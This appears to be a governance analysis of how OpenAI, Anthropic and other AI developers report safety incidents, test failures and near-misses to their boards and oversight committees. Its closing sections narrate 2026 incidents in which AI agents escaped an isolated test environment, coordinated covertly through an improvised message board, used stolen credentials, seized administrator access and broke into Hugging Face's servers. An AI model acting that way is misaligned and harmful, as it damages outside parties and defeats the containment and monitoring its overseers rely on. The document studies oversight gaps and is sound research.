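OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for handling dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

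A result passes through several hands before it gets to a director:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's internal group of safety leaders, reads the report. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a closer look, such as an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.
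3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which should include evidence that they work, the risk that remains and any notable gaps in the information. SAG then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.
4. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the decision.
5. The SSC can review the decision and require reports from leadership. The board can reverse it.

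The chief executive's influence starts well before the fourth step. Leadership appoints SAG's members and chair to one-year terms and can make decisions without SAG's participation. A member who repeatedly gave unwelcome advice might not get a second term. SAG may still give good advice, but it is not independent of management.

SAG also does not have to write to the committee at any step in this sequence. If SAG recommended against deploying a model and the chief executive deployed it anyway, directors would surely want to know, but the framework does not require anyone to tell them. They would learn of the disagreement if leadership volunteered it or if they asked.

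Asking should work reasonably well here, because OpenAI has committed to recording the reports SAG receives, its decisions and its reasons. Toner discovered the missing GPT-4 approvals by requesting this kind of paperwork. If the SSC made a standing request for every SAG recommendation and leadership's response, it would see each disagreement between them.

The framework includes a faster procedure for a severe risk that develops suddenly. SAG can review the matter urgently, and its chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. The procedure has no step for telling the SSC. It makes sense to first alert the people who can shut a system down, but directors would also need to know fairly soon.

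Many failures would never enter this system because it covers only risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applies to deployments with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover, and SAG decides doubtful cases. An agent that escapes a test environment and reads a few files may have done something alarming without triggering a Capabilities Report.

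The first step of the route became controversial in August 2026. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In either case, the published route would still run from staff to SAG to leadership, with the SSC overseeing the result, because the framework does not assign the Capabilities Report to a named team.

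If the newspaper was right, the loss to the committee could be considerable. In May 2024 the head of preparedness was a member, so a director who wanted to know whether a set of results was worrying had an obvious person to ask. When several teams share the work, each can report accurately on its own tests while nobody is responsible for noticing that the results look bad together. But if OpenAI moved some people around and kept the function, little has changed for the committee.

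### Duties and powers, item by item

The table below draws on the 2024 post, the 2025 framework and the California memorandum. Its last column distinguishes duties to report information from powers to ask for it.

| Kind of information | What managers must report to the committee | When | Duty or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluations | Safety evaluations for major releases, and technical assessments of current and future models | No deadline, though the power to delay implies a briefing before release; assessments are "regular" | Duty ("will be briefed") |
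| Post-release monitoring | Reports of ongoing monitoring, with no list of contents | No interval given | Duty ("will continue to receive") |
| Security incidents | **No specific term.** The full board gets general briefings on security, and the SSC's chair gets what the company's board gets | "Periodic" for the full board; no deadline after an incident | Power, plus the general briefings |
| Near-misses | **No specific term** | **No term** | Power |
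| Departures from the framework | **No specific term.** OpenAI undertakes to track and investigate them | **No term** | Power |
| Internal-only models | **No specific term.** The framework applies to significant internal agents, and assessments of "future models" may include some of them | **No term** | Mostly power |

The first two rows cover planned activities. Releases are known in advance, so briefings on them are easy to schedule. The remaining rows mainly cover unexpected events and work that the public doesn't see, and for these the committee relies on its power to ask.

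Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee can require reports and information from leadership as necessary for oversight, and the framework lists no exceptions. But the committee still has to ask, so it would need something like a standing monthly request for a list of incidents and near-misses.

The framework also states that the committee "will be given visibility into processes". This is phrased as a duty, but it covers processes rather than individual events. A manager could fulfill it by showing directors a diagram of how SAG reviews a model, without telling them that staff had once skipped the review.

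The gap looks worst in the row on departures from the framework, given how the former directors learned of the GPT-4 approvals and the test in India. Under the present framework, an employee who noticed something similar could raise it through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI would investigate and, if the report proved true, take corrective action, possibly without any director hearing about any of this.

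The framework requires regular internal and external assessments of the company's security controls, with reports to leadership. It also requires staff to be on call at all hours to respond to incidents. These are good practices, and they produce the kind of record that a committee would want to read, but the framework has no rule for deciding which reports go beyond leadership.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers incidents in more detail. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the newer framework, staff follow an AI Safety Incident Response Plan to judge whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, decide how severe it is and notify the "appropriate internal teams". They then work out whether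 the law requires a report to the authorities and, if so, must meet the legal deadline.

The section on incidents sets deadlines for telling governments but none for telling directors. The response plan, the written consent of September 2024 or the contract on the approval right may set one, and the committee may well have asked for incident reports years ago and received them ever since. The table therefore shows only what an outsider can confirm about the committee's entitlements, and the committee could receive a good deal more.

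### The rewrite that began in 2026

The Preparedness Framework was already out of date when these gaps were first seriously tested. Its latest version dates from April 2025, six months before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain notes that it never mentions there being two OpenAI entities. It also leaves out the committee's own power under the memorandum to require safety measures, and instead gives the board the power to reverse decisions.

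OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs.

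OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company later designated Astra as Critical without updating the framework, and was working out safeguards as the need arose, though OpenAI did slow down while it worked on them. Because the framework had not been updated, the published rules on what to report to the SSC still came from an earlier corporate structure when managers made some of the hardest safety decisions in the company's history.

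A rewrite would be an easy opportunity to fix the reporting terms. The sentence that lets the committee require reports could instead require leadership to send them, with a list of reportable events and a deadline in days for each. A useful list would include any time a model escapes a test environment, even if it causes no harm, and any decision by leadership to overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

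OpenAI has signalled that the new rules will cover earlier stages of development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, and is used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. If the SSC receives these documents, it will have safety documentation to read before a training run continues, much as it already does before a launch.

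### Why a veto might produce real visibility

The best evidence that the committee works comes from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it asked for more information or data before its final review, which delayed the model. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

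The committee's power to request a delay is also evidence about what it is told, because it can use that power only if it hears about a release while there is still time to stop it. A surprise like ChatGPT's launch would be very hard to repeat under that arrangement.

The veto also gives managers a reason to answer questions. A manager who needs the committee's approval to release a model will probably find any missing test results before the planned release date. Without a veto, the same request might go unanswered. The distinction between management's duty to report and the committee's power to ask therefore matters less before a launch, because the committee can withhold approval until it has the data.

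Kolter's expertise makes him much more likely than a typical director to ask whether the tested model was the one customers would get, or whether the testers had tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous capability. Managers who expect such questions will prepare more carefully.

The testimony supports only limited conclusions. Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models he meant or what had worried the members. The lack of pushback might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much. Still, he testified under oath, and the claim of two formal delays is reasonably specific. Even Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI elsewhere, calls the testimony encouraging and marks the company as compliant on this term.

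### Why a veto over launches can miss the event

The argument above depends on managers needing something from the committee. They do before a launch, but they may need nothing from it for months during a training run or an internal test that has gone slightly wrong.

This is a serious gap, because a model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI. Not For Private Gain says it does not know whether the SSC had heard about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models. A committee that learned about models only through launch reviews could have done each review well without learning of the danger.

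A defender of the arrangement can answer that the SSC's remit has never been confined to launches. The written consent covers safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and the approval right in the memorandum extends to the company's safety and security actions in both. If an agent escapes from its test environment, for example, engineers may want to restart the test after a repair. If restarting counts as such an action, managers need the committee's approval, and the committee will learn about the escape through its veto, just as it learns about a launch.

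Whether it does count depends on a contract that the public can't read. OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security" in these terms. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything the SSC's members do and decide, for the purposes of a separate rule requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission. That definition is broad, but it is circular when applied here because it doesn't establish which matters must come to the committee.

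OpenAI's descriptions have tended towards the narrow reading. The briefings it promised in 2024 were for "major model releases", and OpenAI (2025), an update for the Paris AI summit, described the committee's oversight in the same terms. The memorandum's only example of a strong measure is halting a release. None of this prevents the committee from intervening in training, but little in the public texts requires a manager to call Kolter about a strange test result.

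The committee could not sensibly approve every training run and test, because there are too many and directors would soon stop reading the requests. A workable rule would require approval only at a few moments, such as before resuming a test after an escape or before giving an unreleased model internet access for the first time. OpenAI now divides its safeguards in a similar way. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate sections on containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and protecting against misuse after release.

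Judging by the public evidence, the committee is well informed about launches. If its remit is read generously, it also has the authority to find out about training and internal testing, but there is no comparable evidence that it has been told what it needs to know about them.

### Christiano joins

Paul Christiano became the committee's second technical specialist when he was appointed in September 2026. He wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these figures were his own beliefs and not the output of a precise model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

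Christiano worries that AI systems will automate AI research inside a developer, with each improvement producing more and better automated researchers, until progress is too fast for people to control. A company could get far into this process using models it had never released. He has joined the committee to help with this risk, but the committee's clearest right is to hear about launches, and the risk might never show up in one.

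He may be able to change that as a member, since the committee can ask for whatever it wants and he is well placed to know what to ask for. He said he was encouraged that the other members, the rest of the board and the leadership were taking the issues seriously. His statement mentions only the nonprofit's board. If he does not join the company's board, he could be the second nonprofit-only director that the states require, but he would lack the observer's rights that Kolter has.

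Christiano also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. His presence is not proof that the committee is well informed, since a respected specialist on a committee reassures people whether or not managers tell him anything.

Christiano thinks outsiders should judge developers by what they can verify, and by that standard they have little on which to judge the committee. They can check who was appointed and what the memorandum requires, and they have Kolter's testimony about two delays, but they can't check what managers told the committee about any incident, or when. Four evaluators, including the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, have agreed to work with access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their work should provide some outside evidence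 about the company's models and safeguards, but even a good report from them would not reveal what the directors knew.

Under the memorandum, the company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The first was due about a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in this report how managers informed the SSC as they discovered the incidents of 2026, and what the committee did in response.

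## Boards, trustees and safety councils at other AI developers

Anthropic has promised in writing to update its directors every quarter on possible breaches of its main safety policy. The promise covers only that policy and doesn't require updates to the trustees who choose most of the directors. OpenAI's published rules contain no equivalent promise.

### Anthropic's board and its trustees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's for-profit arm. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than this legal form because the form lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

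Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, the trust could appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively controlled the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Three years earlier, the trust had elected only one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Its trustees then included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

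Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) explained when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in July. They therefore have no financial reason to prefer good news, but it is less clear whether they could recognise a bad safety test. Anthropic describes their expertise as including AI safety and national security, while the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

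The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust acts only through its choice of directors. The trustees can't stop a test that is going wrong, so an urgent call about one would be of little direct use to them. To judge whether the directors are doing their job, they most need to know whether the board heard about the event and how it responded.

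The founders could also get rid of the trust if all seven co-founders agreed and the shareholders with voting rights approved it by majority vote. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. The need for all seven to agree makes this a remote threat in ordinary times, but trustees who want to ask awkward questions will be aware of it.

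The board's own safety and risk committee is closer to daily business. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan presumably knows a lot about how a regulated industry reports harm from its products. Neither member is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee has two AI researchers.

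### What managers must tell them

Anthropic sets out its reporting duties in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy.

Employees can report a possible breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose the recipient from a group that includes at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic must investigate each report promptly and document what it finds.

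Managers must then update the board every quarter on all these reports, "whether substantiated or not". If they conclude that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, they must notify the board promptly.

Including unsubstantiated reports is a good idea, because if managers passed on only the complaints they upheld, they could keep one from the directors by rejecting it. If an employee of the invented developer reported that the weapons test had run on last month's model, the directors would hear of the complaint within about three months under Anthropic's rule, even if every manager thought it trivial.

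But the release in that example was due on Monday. The faster duty might not have helped either, because it begins only after managers decide that the report is true and the risk is material, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. The rule also depends on somebody filing a report. It would not cover the expired password case, since an agent that tries a stolen password and fails has not necessarily breached any commitment in the policy.

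Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, cover more ground. They must assess the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place and the reasons for continuing. Each report must also discuss noteworthy cases in which safeguards departed from their previous description, even temporarily. This comes close to requiring Anthropic to report process failures, although managers decide which cases are noteworthy.

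The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then promptly send it to the board and the trustees, along with their decisions and the internal feedback on it. The feedback may be the most useful part, because it shows directors what the company's own experts thought was weak or missing. At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions, so if it makes a false statement about a test, there is a fair chance that one of them will know it is false.

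Directors and trustees therefore normally hear after the decision. The exception is when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by the argument that the developer's models add little risk because competitors' models would create most of the danger anyway. In that case, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. This requirement gives the two bodies the same kind of leverage that a launch veto gives OpenAI's committee.

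A Risk Report may also disclose an event months after it happens. Each report covers the company's models and actions up to a date that may be 30 days before publication, and the next one may not appear for another six months. A safeguard failure the day after the cut-off might not appear in a report for about seven months, unless managers chose to mention it sooner.

Trustees are entitled to regular briefings on plans and developments related to the Risk Reports, including model training, capability tests, and safeguards. The policy doesn't define "regular" or list incidents among the subjects, though a serious incident would be hard to leave out of an honest briefing on safeguards.

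The trustees' strongest right is to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewer. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must have reasons to be candid. It sees everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and it assesses whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. This lets trustees get an expert opinion on tests they cannot judge themselves, such as those for biological weapons.

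However, the review starts from the report, so a reviewer may notice that a test was badly designed but has no obvious way of noticing a break-in that the report omits. Even an honest report has limits. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that models may be aware of its evaluations, which makes their safety harder to assess.

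About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A safety committee should read this kind of review, but the policy does not require managers to give it to the board.

### How the policy changed

The first version of the policy, from 2023, required the board to approve the tests in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often. The requirement may not have achieved much, since directors can approve tests they don't understand, but it did put the tests on their agenda.

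Anthropic reviewed its own compliance at the same time and published the results, which are still in the log of changes kept by Anthropic (2026). It had fallen short in four ways:

- it finished a round of evaluations three days late;
- it replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause may have required;
- some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model;
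- the evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. That is believable for the three days, but outsiders would find it harder to assess for the missing techniques, because a model can look safer than it is when testers have not pushed it hard enough.

The company disclosed these process failures, and the log shows no sign of outside pressure to do so. It doesn't record when the directors heard of them. One lesson Anthropic drew was that it needed a better process for tracking compliance, which suggests that senior managers may not have had a full picture before the review. Anthropic also dealt with the late evaluations partly by lengthening the interval from three months to six. This was reasonable because rushing makes tests worse, but a director would want to know that the company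 had extended a deadline after missing it.

The policy changed more fundamentally in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. The new version also introduces a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

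This also affects what the board hears. The quarterly updates cover possible breaches of the policy, and failing to follow a recommendation is not a breach. If Anthropic misses one of its roadmap goals, for example, that probably doesn't count as non-compliance, and the directors would learn of it from the next Risk Report instead of the quarterly update. Softer rules therefore produce fewer violations to report, even if the underlying safety work has not changed.

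Other changes have gone the opposite way. In February 2026 Anthropic gave employees more channels for reporting non-compliance and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. In April it added rights for the trustees to receive regular briefings, request external reviews and approve reviewers. These rights came late, since the trust had existed for years, but no other version of the policy has so clearly improved what an oversight body can find out.

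In July Anthropic stopped giving the fully unredacted Risk Report to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead set a minimum of 200 readers. It said some material was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a fast-growing company. That reason is sensible, and with 200 readers the report still gets far more scrutiny than a board paper normally does.

### Councils of managers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published safety frameworks in 2025 that assign responsibility for dangerous test results to managers or other staff.

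Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the bodies that review the response when a model reaches a warning threshold include two internal councils, the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The board of Alphabet, the parent company, oversees Google DeepMind, but the framework does not require the councils to report incidents to that board.

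At Meta, a leadership team decides whether to release a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about what people may post on Meta's social networks and has no role in supervising the company's managers.

Under Microsoft's framework, executive officers or their delegates make the decision. The framework also refers to board oversight, and the remit of the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee includes responsible AI. Microsoft therefore comes closer than the other three to connecting the subject with its directors, but its framework does not list events that managers must report to the committee.

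xAI's framework proposed to appoint "risk owners", members of staff who would each take responsibility for particular risks. SpaceX now owns xAI, so the relevant board is the one that also oversees rockets and satellites.

Despite their names, G42's Frontier AI Governance Board and the Executive Risk Council in Anthropic's 2024 plans should not be counted as oversight bodies. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and under its 2025 framework the board's members are company officers such as the general counsel. The council was to oversee Anthropic's security programmes, with executive leadership as its sponsor.

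Internal safety councils may well prevent more accidents than boards do. Their members understand the models, can meet the same afternoon and can send an engineer to look at a log. A company that could have only one might reasonably choose a good internal council over four part-time directors.

A council still can't do the board's job, because its members work for the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise. Suppose the invented developer's safety council learns about the misapplied weapons test on the Friday before the release. One member runs the team that made the mistake, another has promised the product to customers, and the chief executive sets everyone's pay. They may still do the right thing, but if they release the model and repeat the test later, nobody with authority over the chief executive will know there was a decision to make.

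When a company announces that its safety council reviewed an incident, someone must still tell the directors. If no one has a written duty to do so, that person will usually be an executive who took part in the review.

Boards at Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX have a harder time learning about AI incidents because the companies are so large. Large companies often decide what to report to directors based on its financial impact. An AI agent's break-in at a small firm might cost the developer less than a routine contract dispute, so under that test the board would not hear about it, even though it might reveal a serious weakness in how the developer contains its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have less of this problem because AI is their whole business.

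### An outside comparison of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria are grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's response. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggestion for improvement.

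Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Governance showed the widest gap between best and typical practice. A developer that matched the highest score on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, but the median developer scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to invent good methods of analysing AI risk. If so, the low governance scores are the hardest to excuse, because developers can write reporting rules without a scientific breakthrough.

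Two of the detailed results bear on what directors hear. One is for having an executive specifically responsible for risk, who could be a second source of information besides the chief executive. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25%, and the median was zero. The other is for internal audit, the staff who check other departments' work and in many companies report to a committee of directors. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero.

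Another criterion covers reporting risk to both senior management and the board. This grouping suits a study of risk management, but a report can reach every senior manager without reaching a director. G42, for example, commits to sharing evaluation reports at least every six months. A fixed interval is better than the unspecified "regular" briefings common elsewhere, but if the reports go only as far as G42's own Governance Board, they reach company officers and not an oversight body.

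Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what developers had written down, which may differ from what developers do, and that they gave credit more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality. A company that disclosed little in its framework but had an excellent private briefing system would score badly. Scoring also took some judgement. The study came out in December 2025, so Anthropic's 34% applies to the old version of its policy. The rights the trustees have since gained might raise the score, and the softer commitments might lower it.

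The table compares the published commitments. For every developer except Anthropic it refers to the 2025 frameworks, and private board procedures may require more.

| Developer | Who decides on serious AI risks | Is this an oversight body? | Events that managers must report to directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in special cases the board and LTBT must also approve | The board and LTBT are | Possible policy breaches every quarter, and confirmed material ones promptly. **No general duty** for incidents or near-misses |
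| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Internal safety councils | No | None listed |
| Meta | A leadership team | No | None listed |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | No, though a board committee covers responsible AI | None listed, only a general reference to board oversight |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Staff, including "risk owners" | No | None listed |

### The test incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had set up the evaluations wrongly and that they dated back to April.

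Anthropic's reporting duties to its directors are poorly suited to this case. The quarterly updates cover reports of non-compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a wrongly configured test might not breach that policy. Even if it did, an employee would first have to report it as a breach. The break-ins were clearly relevant to the next Risk Report as evidence of how the models behave, but that report could have been months away. The trustees' right to regular briefings took effect at the end of April, but no dates were fixed for the briefings.

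Anthropic's directors probably knew about the break-ins before 30 July, although the published rules may have allowed managers to tell them nothing until the summer was over. It is very unlikely that managers waited that long. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock market listing in June, and a company preparing to sell shares has strong legal reasons to brief its board before announcing that its product has broken into other people's computers. It is not public whether the directors knew for weeks or for a day, or when managers themselves found out, which may have been long after April.

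A majority of Anthropic's directors would have known about the recent cybersecurity incidents by 26 October at the latest. The company filed its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), that day, and US law requires a majority of directors to sign it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus cites the incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. This is weak evidence that the company told the directors, since they could have read about the break-ins in a newspaper three months earlier. The trustees don't sign the prospectus, so it isn't evidence of what they knew.

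How managers explain the incidents to the board matters as much as when they report them. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. According to a criticism from Nathan Calvin, relayed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later walked this back. If the directors had received the same explanation, they would have heard about the event on time but misjudged how worried to be. A better checklist is an adequate response to a configuration error, but not to a model that attacks strangers when a checklist fails.

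Anthropic's trustees can test such an explanation by asking for an external review of the relevant part of a Risk Report. It is not publicly known whether they have done so for these incidents. The company's annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. The trustees could use that commentary in future editions to say when managers told them about serious events and whether they were satisfied with the answers.

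Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models did similar things in testing, but even less is known about what their boards heard. Neither company is publicly known to have said when it told its directors, and their 2025 frameworks set no reporting deadline from which an outsider could estimate the date. Both companies' internal reviewers may have responded within hours. Under the published rules, Alphabet's and Meta's directors could have received a full account the same week or a line in a quarterly summary of security matters.

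## How warning signs travelled inside OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, coordinated without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had noticed part of this behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in.

Most of the public evidence about who noticed what comes from two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August, a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week, and other state authorities had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI therefore had reason to choose its words carefully, so the failures it admits are probably real, but it may have left others out.

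### A team notices in late May

During training runs in May, agents meant to work alone began leaving notes for one another on an internal server. By 26 May some had also gained internet access. Around that time "an internal team" noticed both an agent using this improvised message board and instances of unauthorized internet access. Neither document names the team or describes whom, if anyone, it told.

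What the team saw was a near-miss. A safeguard had failed, but nothing in OpenAI's description of the team's observation involves harm to anyone.

The later investigation found that a small incident had happened on the same day in May. Agents doing unrelated research came across six Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew before the investigation that its agents had used other people's credentials on Hugging Face's platform.

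There was also a process failure if a rule required the team to pass its observation on. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it described that same month in its Frontier Governance Framework, but the plan itself isn't public. If it covered agents that evade their network restrictions, somebody skipped a required step. Otherwise, the team may have followed every rule it had, which would be harder to put right because checking whether staff had followed the rules would reveal no problem.

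### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator access to the internal service that they had been using as a message board. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation. They also connected it to the message board and to the agents' use of the service to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

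Much of the system worked that day. The tool raised an alarm, and people investigated and found the right source. Their advice looks bad in retrospect, but there is a reasonable explanation. The evaluation measures how well models can break into software, and OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off. Someone on call would therefore expect alarms that look like an attack, and a team that stopped at every alarm would never finish the test.

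That explanation doesn't cover the message board. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, so even if the hacking was normal, their coordination was a sign that the test environment had failed.

The responders understood this as another near-miss, with suspicious activity and no known damage. But an incident had begun the day before, when the agents took unauthorised control of a company system, which they kept for more than a week. OpenAI's account suggests that responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. It doesn't suggest that the advice to continue broke any rule, so there is no clear process failure here either.

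### The incident of 5 July and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity became so heavy that the service went down. On 5 July responders opened a security incident, found an unauthorised administrator-level user on the service, and took the service offline. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

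This counts as an incident because it involved an outage and an administrator-level compromise, although responders found damage only inside OpenAI. The repair was sensible for a flaw in one piece of software but inadequate for agents that kept looking for ways out and told one another when they found one.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered. This is surprising, because two groups at OpenAI already knew of the board's existence, the most important fact. The internal team had seen it in May, and according to the technical report, responders had linked the 27 June alert to it only eight days before 5 July.

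OpenAI has not explained how this happened, but the cause could have been mundane. When on-call staff decide that an event is too minor to stop a test, they have usually also decided that it is too minor to report to their superiors. Their finding might have stayed in a closed ticket that nobody reopened when the service failed a week later.

The published documents show that OpenAI restarted the evaluation without understanding what the agents had been doing. The restart would count as a process failure if OpenAI's procedures required staff to understand the cause of a compromise before resuming, but the documents don't establish whether there was such a requirement.

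### The break-in and the connection

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios, which cited the technical report. This was clearly an incident, and it harmed an outside company.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the intrusion, but for several days the company was asking about it as a possible victim.

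OpenAI learned the truth about the break-in at Hugging Face through an alert about a separate incident. After the break-in, the agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there. The technical report's timeline puts the alert at 12:03 and the first steps to stop the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

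On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which already knew that the same credentials had been stolen. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI went public quickly, within a day or so of understanding what had happened. But if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have found out considerably later. It would probably still have found out, because Hugging Face's investigators had a clue that pointed to OpenAI.

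### How much of this is hindsight

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its post that they "should have". In the post, it also conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

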